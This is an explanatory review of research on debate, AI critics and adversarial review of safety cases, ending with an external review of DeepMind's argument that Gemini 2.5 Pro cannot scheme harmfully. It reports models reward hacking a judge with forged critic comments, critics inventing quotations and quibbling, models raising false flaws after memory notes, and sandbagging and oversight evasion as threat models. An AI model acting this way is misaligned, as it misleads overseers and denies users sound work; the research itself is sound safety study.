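An unopposed consultant defending a false answer talked people out of the correct one about half the time. A manager who rightly thinks a safety argument is sound could be misled in the same way if they hear only from a critic assigned to attack it. Adding an opponent made this less common. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

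People's confidence ratings were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the result, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the score of people who had heard from one consultant.

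### A larger experiment with less familiar claims

The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, in which copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, also included 507 human judges. In each condition, the researchers had about half of these judges start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and each human judge assessed only one claim.

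Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate about the claim they were judging. In the consultancy group it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people, of whom 38 were right before reading the debate and 53 afterwards.

This is good evidence that the debates changed people's answers for the better, but weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. The debate group started well below 50%, so some of its improvement could have come from people abandoning a false belief and then guessing. With only 92 people, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The 9-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

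Combining several people's verdicts looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues grouped the participants' answers and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. An organisation could easily copy this by having several managers read a safety argument and its critique, record their verdicts separately and then vote.

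### Winning by style or by speaking first

Debate rewards whatever convinces the judge, which may not be the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Four debates were ordinary. In the other 64, one side used a manipulative tactic, such as padding its speeches, using jargon, committing logical fallacies or fixing the judge's attention on an early piece of information. The researchers told the debaters not to invent facts. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit.

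The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, so their effect was not purely stylistic.

Liu and colleagues first tried each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if it swayed at least one of them in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so the average effect of untested rhetoric could well be smaller. But a model trained to win debates would also keep the tactics that worked.

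Speaking order may have mattered even more. People named the real culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. However, the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the first two may have been easier. The figures also fit a preference for the first speaker, whom people chose 63% of the time in the first two stories and 59% in the other two, but four stories are too few to separate these explanations.

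Either way, average accuracy was only about 52%. The researchers made the task hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom earlier readers found most suspicious, and most of the debates contained a manipulation. Still, an honest opponent in every debate did not make these judges reliable.

Irving and colleagues suggested countering an order effect by having both debaters speak at once or by holding a second debate with the order reversed. In a safety review, the developer's document normally comes first, which would favour the developer if first speakers have an advantage. Half of the managers could read the critique first. Directing managers towards evidence they can check might also help. Among the participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the rest. But nobody told participants what to focus on, so those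 who chose physical evidence may simply have been better at solving the case.

### When AI models are the judges

Having people judge every debate is expensive, so developers would like to use AI judges. Carro and colleagues gave the same kinds of debates to several models, without instructing them to hold any particular belief:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
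| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so the debates had much more room to lower their accuracy than to raise it. The human participants knew much less beforehand, which may partly explain why the results for people and models differed.

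Elasky and colleagues gave AI judges harder questions and found a clearer pattern. A critic agreed or disagreed with a solution to a coding or logic problem, and then a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the model that wrote the solution argued for it without a critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

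Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. According to Elasky and colleagues, the successful pairs met two conditions. The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The judge in one unsuccessful pair was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. In the correct verdicts that the researchers examined, it worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. A busy manager might similarly stop reading the test records once a critic has reported on them. But both conditions failed in both unsuccessful pairs, so five pairs are not enough to tell which condition matters more, or whether the more capable models simply did better.

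The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This may not hold for models trained to debate, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra rebuttal helped when the judge was weak. In the coding tests, adding a second consultant did not help as much as adding a critic, so the improvement did not come only from giving the judge more to read.

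When these critics made mistakes, they usually approved a wrong solution rather than inventing an objection to a correct one. A critic that is free to agree may therefore have good precision but miss real flaws. Elasky and colleagues did not test a critic that always had to disagree, so their results don't show whether such a critic would have caught more wrong solutions or how many false objections it would have raised.

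### From two answers to a list of flaws

In nearly all of these experiments, the judge chooses between two answers, one of which the experimenters know is right. Researchers can therefore measure whether an assigned opponent leads people to the truth, which they could not do in Nemeth's experiments with devil's advocates.

A safety review can take the same form if the judge only has to decide whether the argument is sound. Suppose again that 30% of safety arguments are unsound, and that the judge is right 70% of the time about sound and unsound arguments alike, roughly the accuracy of Rahman and colleagues' participants after a debate. An argument this judge calls unsound has a 50% chance of being unsound, up from 30% before the verdict. An argument the judge approves still has a 16% chance of being unsound. Such verdicts could justify further review, but they would be a poor basis for deciding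 to launch.

The developer also needs to know what to fix, but a correct verdict can rest on false objections, as it did with Critic C. In the two-answer format, each debater also knows exactly which claim to attack, but someone reviewing a safety argument has to discover whether anything is wrong with it, and there may be several unrelated problems. Irving and colleagues were unsure how well debate would work for questions that depend on combining many lines of evidence, since each debate follows only one.

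The debaters in these experiments also usually had equal access to the evidence. Irving and colleagues' theory relies on this balance, because a much stronger debater may tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. A developer nearly always knows more about its system than an outside critic does. In the water company example, the critic might suspect that the developer had hand-picked the 40 exercises, but could not prove it without seeing the ones left out. Two debaters working only from the published document could argue about the score of 4 indefinitely without settling it.

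Elasky and colleagues' coding problems come closest to open-ended review, because the critic has to work out whether a solution fails and why. But a single failed test proves a program wrong, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether 40 exercises resemble real attacks. Researchers could bring debate experiments closer to safety reviews by planting several flaws in a long argument, leaving other arguments sound, and asking the judge to name the objection that decided each verdict. Engineers could then check whether that objection was correct and count the planted flaws that the debaters never mentioned.

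## Do AI critics told or trained to attack find real errors?

A developer can make an AI critic more aggressive by instructing it to look for faults, or by rewarding it during training when its attacks succeed. Such instructions can make a critic report more real errors, but they also produce more false alarms. Critics rewarded for successful attacks learn to quibble, and some learn to invent faults, yet the model they criticise can still become more accurate.

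### What models miss when nobody asks for criticism

Models overlook many faults when their task is simply to be helpful. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave eleven models 4,623 requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports products and books. Each request contained a fault that should have stopped the model from just answering. One user, for example, wanted a book with a font size above 12 points, although the catalogue did not record font sizes. Without being told to look for faults, the models pointed out 51.5% of them on average.

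Two old Llama models pulled that average down by detecting only about a fifth of the faults. The other nine detected between 54% and 60%, and a model that detected a fault usually explained it correctly. Other AI models scored the responses, but two graduate students who checked 500 responses agreed with the scores 82.6% of the time.

A bigger limitation is that the detection rate covers only flawed requests. A model that complained about every request would have scored almost perfectly, so the result measures recall but not precision. Recommending a book also differs from reviewing a document, where the reviewer knows that someone wants to hear about problems.

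Models had noticed some of the faults they failed to mention. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on flawed questions, most of which combined text with images. On average, the models pointed out only 33.2% of the flaws, though silently correcting an error also counted as a miss. Models that reasoned before answering often identified the question's error while reasoning, then left it out of the answer. A model asked to summarise the water company argument might likewise notice that the testers provided no web browser but leave this out of its summary. An instruction to report problems could therefore raise recall without making the model any better at spotting them.

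### A complaint about lenient feedback

A model can also become too critical even when nobody tells it to attack. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write notes in one session and read them in later ones. A user described a setback, such as failing an exam, that uncritical feedback had caused, and complained about being reassured instead of corrected. The model could save a note about this. In a new session with the note loaded, it gave feedback on 40 sound arguments.

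Without a note, none of the five Claude models asserted flaws in more than 4% of the sound arguments. With a note, the rate rose to 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8. In about 92% of the notes, the models had turned the complaint into an explicit general rule for evaluating the user's work. The notes also made all five models mark down correct mathematical proofs.

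The user never directly asked for harsh criticism, so a plain instruction to attack might have a different effect. The set of sound arguments was small, and another Claude model judged whether the feedback asserted a flaw. Liang and colleagues tested these notes mainly on good work, so their results measure false alarms but not whether the notes helped models catch more real flaws, the opposite of the gap in RPCBench.

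Another of their experiments allows a rough estimate of the best case. Without a note, Fable 5 missed 18.7% of the fallacies in a separate set of flawed arguments. If 30 of 100 arguments were flawed, it would object to about 24 of the flawed ones and at most 3 of the sound ones, for a precision of about 90%. With the note, it would object to about 38 of the sound ones. Even if it also caught all 30 flawed ones, its precision would fall to 44%, with about six more false alarms for each additional flaw it caught. That might be worth it before a dangerous launch, but not for most routine reviews.

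### Measuring both kinds of mistake

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured both detection and false alarms by having an AI auditor review short programs written by another company's model. Of these programs, 110 had passed the tests the auditor could see but failed hidden ones, and 150 had passed both. Over eight separate readings, the auditor flagged 30.0% of the defective programs and 16.0% of the correct ones at least once.

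Dong then added one sentence to the auditor's rules, telling it to find what the visible tests did not cover. Detection rose by 30.9 percentage points, and false alarms on correct programs rose by 20.7 points. So the auditor became more willing to object, but that may not explain all of the gain in detection. Without the new sentence, pooling 20 readings from three different auditors had raised detection by only 18.2 points for a similar increase in false alarms. The sentence probably helped because it told the auditor where to look. A safety critic might similarly do better if told to compare the test conditions with customers' use than if told to attack.

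Finding more errors did not clearly lead to better programs. In a smaller comparison, the new sentence raised the share of programs that passed the hidden tests after one revision by 5.4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.9 to 12.1.

How the instructions describe the task can matter as much as how critical they are. In another of Dong's studies, an auditor reviewed single steps of longer scientific programs. When the instructions opened with the whole scientific problem, the auditor flagged 87.7% of defective steps and 68.7% of correct ones, partly because it faulted single steps for not solving the whole problem. When the instructions presented the step as the task, the figures fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. A critic reviewing one chapter of a safety case could make the same mistake by objecting that the chapter omits evidence presented elsewhere.

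Some apparent false alarms are correct, however. When Dong read the auditor's objections to supposedly clean reports and data, some described real defects Dong had introduced by accident. Anyone testing critics on "sound" safety arguments would also have to check whether the objections are correct, because a long document probably contains flaws that nobody planted.

The choice of reviewer also affects false alarms. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad problems. Different models then accepted or rejected each answer, and Gemini could revise the rejected ones once.

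| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| The same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58% |
| A mid-sized model from another family | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64% |
| A weak model from another family | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52% |

The model reviewing its own work had the highest recall, but its precision was 69%, compared with 96% for the mid-sized model. Its false alarms did little damage because Gemini ignored 15 of the 18. In the other three cases, Gemini changed a right answer to a wrong one. The gain from 52% to 58% could be due to chance.

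Tanveer calls this a pilot. The comparison makes the mid-sized model look somewhat better than it should, because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, which could have hidden some false alarms. The table shows that the reviewer that rejects the most wrong answers may not be the most useful, but it doesn't show that a reviewer from a different family is always better, because the reviewers also differed in ability.

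### How debate training works

A critic told to be fair may stop being fair if training rewards something else. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), tests what happens when training rewards a critic for winning. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of answering correctly, which is called reward hacking. A critic might prevent this by pointing out errors the judge would miss.

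The researchers used competition-style mathematics problems. Each round went as follows:

1. A generator writes a solution with a final answer. It can reason privately first.
2. A critic reads the problem and the solution, and writes a critique within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. A judge reads everything and votes on whether the generator's final answer is correct. The researchers sample eight independent votes.
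4. The generator receives *r*, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − *r*.

If six votes support the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both roles and learned from both. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained further. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run.

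This reward gives the critic no reason to admit that a solution is correct. If it concedes and all eight votes go to the generator, it receives 0. If it raises a quibble instead, it receives 1/8 for turning one vote and 0 for turning none. An objection that turns a vote receives the same reward whether it is true or false. Apart from penalties for length and format, the reward can't fall below 0, so conceding never brings a higher reward than quibbling in this case.

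### What training did to the generator

Even with this incentive, training with a critic produced a more accurate generator than training without one:

| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The gain was still small, at two percentage points, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

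The more important difference is that the generator's accuracy stayed close to its peak with a critic but fell after the peak without one, even as its reward kept rising. A developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and could easily train for too long.

When trained without a critic, the generator also learned to write comments in its solutions as if they came from the judge or a critic. In one problem about a pile of letters, it gave the wrong answer and added that "Bob", its name for the absent critic, could find no flaws, and the judge accepted the solution. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Generators trained with a critic did not develop these tricks, although they still took shortcuts and occasionally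 declared a problem faulty.

### What training did to the critic

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It sometimes identified steps the generator had skipped or failed to justify. It also learned to complain about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Those complaints occasionally won a vote or two but seldom a majority.

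By then, the final answers were right about three-quarters of the time. If the critic attacked nearly every solution, only about a quarter of its critiques could have been about a wrong answer. Some of the others may have found real gaps in the reasoning behind a right answer, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did not count how many objections were valid. The precision and recall of the critiques therefore cannot be calculated from their results.

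In two published examples, the critic confidently announced a "single, outcome-changing error", and a reader could not have told from the tone that only one of the errors was real. In the first, the generator worked out a lower limit for a quantity and wrongly assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed this out, and the judge rejected the solution. In the second, the generator solved a problem about logarithms correctly, but the critic claimed that the solution contradicted itself. The judge checked the algebra and accepted the solution.

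The wording of the critic's instructions made no lasting difference. Most critics started out with instructions to act as "honest brokers" who confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. Another was told to present the strongest evidence against the solution or, if it found no error, to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking. Both kinds learned the same adversarial nitpicking, as expected given that they received the same reward for the same votes. However, only one of the four main debate runs used the attacking instructions, and the researchers compared the behaviour partly by automated reading, so they may have missed small differences.

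In early experiments without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, although critics allowed 150 words became more aggressive and used bold type for emphasis. The researchers think that critics trained in debate will probably hack the judge unless something restricts them.

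A strict word limit can also rule out objections that need a longer explanation. A critic can report in a few words that the testers provided no web browser, but may need more than 150 to explain why the choice of 40 exercises undermines a claim about real attacks. A safety review could instead limit the number of objections and let the critic attach evidence to each.

The critic behaved worst when the judge was weakest, in another experiment where the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic regularly invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and it easily persuaded the judge. The critic's valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. A busy manager who skims a safety argument might be almost as easy to fool.

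Letting the generator reply made the weak judge more accurate, and the generator's peak accuracy nearly matched what it reached with the stronger judge and no reply. The replies were not always good arguments, since the generator also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic of dishonesty, but they gave the judge another account to compare with the critique. A developer reviewing a safety argument could stop some fabrication more easily by using a simple program to check that every quotation in the critique appears in the document.

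### How bad objections can coexist with better answers

The generator was able to improve even while its critic was learning to quibble, because it only needs correct solutions to earn more reward than wrong ones. A critic that attacks every solution can widen that difference if its attacks are more convincing against wrong solutions, even if they also make the judge reject many correct ones.

Suppose that 75% of solutions are correct, and that the judge votes as follows (the figures are invented):

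| | Votes for correct solutions | Votes for wrong solutions | Generator's gain from being correct | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 95% | 75% | 20 points | 77.5% |
| Critic attacks everything | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 65% |

The critic makes the judge's verdicts less accurate overall but doubles the reward for getting the answer right. Training could therefore improve the generator while leaving anyone who relied on the verdicts worse informed. The main experiment had a better outcome, because with a critic the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer than without one.

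One run with the weakened judge came closer to the invented case. The researchers told both sides to mislead the judge, but the generator soon stopped doing so because solving the problems was an easier way to win. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge accepted many of them. The generator still reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the generator also improved while the critic persuaded the judge with spurious critiques, and this judge hacking got worse during training. Wells and colleagues used easier mathematics problems, most of which their model could already solve, and limited how long it could reason, so it is unclear why the judge held up better in one experiment than in the other.

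In both experiments, the critic served mainly to train the generator. A safety review needs the critique itself, because managers will read it and engineers will act on it. A developer could use debate to train a model that writes better safety arguments and still end up with an unreliable critic.

### Does the critic need to be trained?

An ordinary critic with suitable instructions may provide most of the benefit. Gould and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, tested this without training a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in coding, formal proof and abstract puzzles, and 50 critiques of each solution. They then used a weaker judge's scores to calculate what would happen if each side submitted whichever of several attempts the judge rated best.

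Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge liked best made the coding answers less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. But choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, instead of a random one, made no measurable difference to accuracy on any of the three kinds of problem. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and the researchers say it does not settle whether optimising the critic helps.

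They also noticed that false objections can discredit true ones. To save money, they gave the critics no private space to reason, so the critics often listed and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one. By then the judge had become suspicious. A critic that checks its objections privately and submits only those that survive might be more persuasive as well as more precise.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, by contrast, found in early experiments that a frozen, untrained critic did no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. The results may differ because a generator in training can discover tricks that work against a fixed critic on many problems, whereas choosing the best of several attempts only selects from what the model would already write. Gould and colleagues' result is probably more relevant to a single review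 of a safety argument, where no generator is learning to beat the critic, and it gives no reason to prefer a critic trained to win.

### Training a model to argue both sides

In the DeepMind experiment, one model learned both to write solutions and to attack them, but it always chose its own answer when writing solutions. Arnesen, Rein and Michael came closer to switch-side debate in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their model learned by debating itself (self-play) on questions about a text. Each question had two possible answers, and the model had to defend the wrong one half the time.

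The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes debates about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the debaters can read but the judge can't. Debaters can support their claims with certified quotations, which would have stopped the DeepMind critics from inventing quotations. Arnesen and colleagues found that training the debaters made the judge more accurate, while earlier attempts had produced no significant improvement.

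This is some of the best evidence that practice on both sides can produce useful AI debaters, but it does not isolate the effect of switching sides. That would require a comparison with models trained for the same time only to attack or only to defend. Research on student debaters lacks this comparison too. Also, one of the two answers was always wrong, so the model never had to determine whether there was anything to attack.

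### Rewarding correct objections

The critics may have nitpicked even when they could recognise a correct solution. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues separately trained a critic with the correct answers available. It learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suspect the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or changed its verdict too rarely.

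Developers could apply the more successful reward to safety arguments by planting flaws in some, leaving others sound, and rewarding the critic for naming a planted flaw or approving a sound argument. The critic might learn to recognise only the kinds of flaw that engineers think to plant, so developers would also have to test it on flaws found in real reviews.

Designing a reward that works in practice is hard even when the theory is sound. The prover–estimator procedure, for instance, rewards one side for accurate probabilities instead of for winning a fixed position. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play it and carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but they still describe a problem of misaligned incentives.

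A simpler change would be to keep rewarding the critic for winning votes but penalize it for false objections. Suppose engineers can check only one objection in ten. A quibble that wins one vote earns 0.125, so the penalty must exceed 1.25 for the quibble to lose reward on average. If a quibble can win half the votes, the penalty must exceed 5.

Large fines would discourage some useful objections as well. Suppose a correct objection wins every vote and a mistaken one wins none. With a fine of 5, the critic would do better to withhold any objection with less than a one-in-three chance of being right. Yet if an objection takes a day to check and a missed flaw wastes five days, even an objection with a one-in-five chance is worth reporting. Checking every objection would not change this, because the fine would still have to exceed 0.5 to deter the same quibble, and the average penalty for a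 mistaken objection would be as large as before. The developer could instead let the critic send its weaker doubts to the engineers as questions, with no reward or fine.

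## What happens when reviewers set out to refute a real safety argument?

Reviews of real safety cases show what kinds of objections people raise when they try to refute a safety argument, and how many of those objections the people who wrote the argument had already thought of. It is harder to tell which objections are right, because there is no list of the actual flaws to check them against, as there is when researchers plant flaws in a program or proof. Sometimes only an accident reveals what the reviewers missed.

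### A safety case for an aircraft that caught fire

RAF Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturers had finished a safety case the year before, concluding that the Nimrod was safe. The judge Charles Haddon-Cave led an inquiry into the loss and published the findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

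In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the safety case had left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the fatal one. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's explanation that, although the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, the people doing it widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

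Haddon-Cave called such documents self-fulfilling prophecies because their writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking how it might not be. The inquiry recommended renaming them "Risk Cases". Haddon-Cave also endorsed the safety engineer Tim Kelly's warning that a safety case needs both a skilled writer and someone skilled at challenging its assumptions, who is too often missing.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises a more general criticism from the engineer Nancy Leveson, that starting by presuming a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and ignore evidence against it. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson added that reviewers have the same bias as authors. If so, a second reader who also expects the system to be safe will not help much. Leveson's remedy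 is for people to try to show that the system is unsafe.

The Nimrod case supports this remedy less than it first appears to. The inquiry blamed incompetence and cynicism as well as the assumption that the aircraft was safe. The engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft had no part in the safety case, and few of them knew it existed. A mechanic who had seen the fuel leaks might have pointed out the danger without being told to attack the document. Haddon-Cave also knew where the fire had started when he called the risk obvious, so hindsight may have biased his judgment.

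Direct evidence is scarce. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible. Habli and colleagues treat the objection as credible in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, but point out that researchers have done little to test whether safety cases work.

### How defeaters and counter-cases work

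Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 makes the search for flaws part of writing the safety case. It requires the argument to be indefeasible. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) defines this as meaning that the argument's authors have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change the assessment. Few arguments about a new technology could literally meet that standard, but it gives authors a reason to collect objections.

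A reviewer goes through the argument and attaches each defeater to the part it challenges. The authors can then show that the defeater is mistaken, change the argument, or accept the remaining doubt and explain why the risk is tolerable. If they list a defeater without answering it, the safety case is incomplete.

A counter-case combines objections into an argument with its own top-level claim and supporting evidence. In the water company example, the top-level claim could be that the model's score on the 40 exercises does not justify the developer's conclusion. The missing tools and the hand-picked exercises would support that claim. The pilot study would support a stronger top-level claim, that the conclusion is false.

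Showing that a safety argument is insufficient is a weaker refutation than showing that the system is unsafe, but it is much easier. A reviewer who claims the system is unsafe has to find some way it could do harm, while one who claims the argument is insufficient may only have to ask for more evidence than anyone could supply.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, six reviewers applied Leveson's suggestion to a real argument about AI and tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work in total. They had experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, though some had never worked on a safety case.

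Their target was Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. As the reviewers describe it, the argument has two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and stealth. Situational awareness is an understanding of its own circumstances, such as how the developer has deployed it. The stealth would have to match that of the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight already stops everyone else from doing severe harm.
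2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. The evidence is that it did badly on 5 tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness.

This structure makes the conclusion look very secure, but that security depends heavily on the premise that harm requires both abilities. Suppose, using invented figures, that the tests make it 90% likely that the model lacks enough stealth and, independently, 90% likely that it lacks enough awareness. If harm requires both abilities, the chance that the model lacks at least one of them is 99% (1 − 0.1 × 0.1). If either ability is enough to cause harm, the model has to lack both, and the chance of that is only 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

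The reviewers attacked that premise. They argued that a model with little awareness might still do harm if its users supply the relevant information. A model with little stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight, or do harm openly with their approval. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities.

They also pointed out that the guidance for this kind of safety case discourages either-or arguments. This either-or argument is valid if harm requires both abilities, but that premise may be false, so the objection is about more than format.

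### Severe harm without stealth

The reviewers then looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had done severe harm without exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, losing the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the normal checks failed to stop one bad change that nobody was trying to hide.

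Only the CrowdStrike example meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm. DeepMind had not defined the term, so the reviewers set a threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million.

DeepMind could also reply that both cases were accidents, whereas its argument concerns deliberate sabotage. This is reasonable but only partly defends the premise, because if a harmful change can get through by accident, someone could make one on purpose and would mainly have to hide the intention. However, a saboteur can't rely on the checks failing at the right moment, so the examples don't show how much stealth sabotage would take.

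A better counter-example would involve ordinary people deliberately deceiving their employer. The reviewers briefly mention Société Générale, the French bank where a trader concealed huge unauthorised positions. DeepMind might answer that this trader was unusually skilled at concealment, but it would then have to specify how much skill is enough, and its argument lacks that information.

DeepMind's diagram of the argument lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that ordinary oversight is sufficient. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short comparison with human employees. So the premise had little support even without the counter-examples.

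### Three counter-cases

The reviewers built three counter-cases, each meant to show that the argument does not rule out Gemini causing severe harm. They did not try to prove that it would.

The first concerns the tests. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers estimated that there were about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. DeepMind had also mostly tested the model by itself, although in use it might have tools, memory and information from other systems.

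This counter-case includes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model with some situational awareness might realise that it was being tested for situational awareness and hide what it had. Sandbagging could make both sets of results misleading at once. Even the 99% in the example above would then be too high, because it was calculated on the assumption that the two results were independent.

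The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini lacked the particular skills tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. This is more useful than a pass or fail verdict because it shows which inference needs more evidence.

The second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who would check the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut it down. The reviewers also doubted that oversight designed for employees would work as well for AI, which can act faster than people and produce more than they can read. People may also trust the AI too much, or have commercial reasons to check it less.

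According to the third counter-case, no test of a model can justify deploying it unless the developer's organisation is also sound. For example, results for one version may not hold for the next, so the developer needs a reliable way to control changes. It also needs to check the test equipment, employ competent safety staff, and give someone the authority to stop a launch.

### Which objections threaten the conclusion?

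The objections differ in what DeepMind would have to do about them:

| Objection | What it challenges | What an answer would require |
|---|---|---|
| People have caused severe harm without exceptional stealth | A premise the conclusion needs | A lower threshold for stealth, or evidence that oversight works |
| A model's surroundings may supply the awareness it lacks | A premise the conclusion needs | Tests of the whole system in use |
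| Nine of the 11 awareness tests are alike | Evidence for a premise | More varied tests |
| The model may have done badly on purpose | Evidence for both abilities | Tests designed to rule this out |
| "Severe harm" and "internal deployment" have no definition | Scope | Definitions |
| The top-level claim is not limited to scheming | Scope | Narrower wording |
| No written argument links the test results to the claims | Mainly format | A few more paragraphs, if the links are sound |
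| The argument covers the model but not the organisation | Use of the argument to justify a launch | Separate evidence about the organisation |

The first four could each change a decision. One of the scope objections affects how serious the other objections are, even though it looks like a request for tidier wording. DeepMind's top-level claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. Read literally, that includes accidental harm, and the CrowdStrike example counts heavily against it. If the claim covers only deliberate scheming, the example is much weaker. A manager who saw only the top-level claim could easily believe that the tests had ruled out far more than they had.

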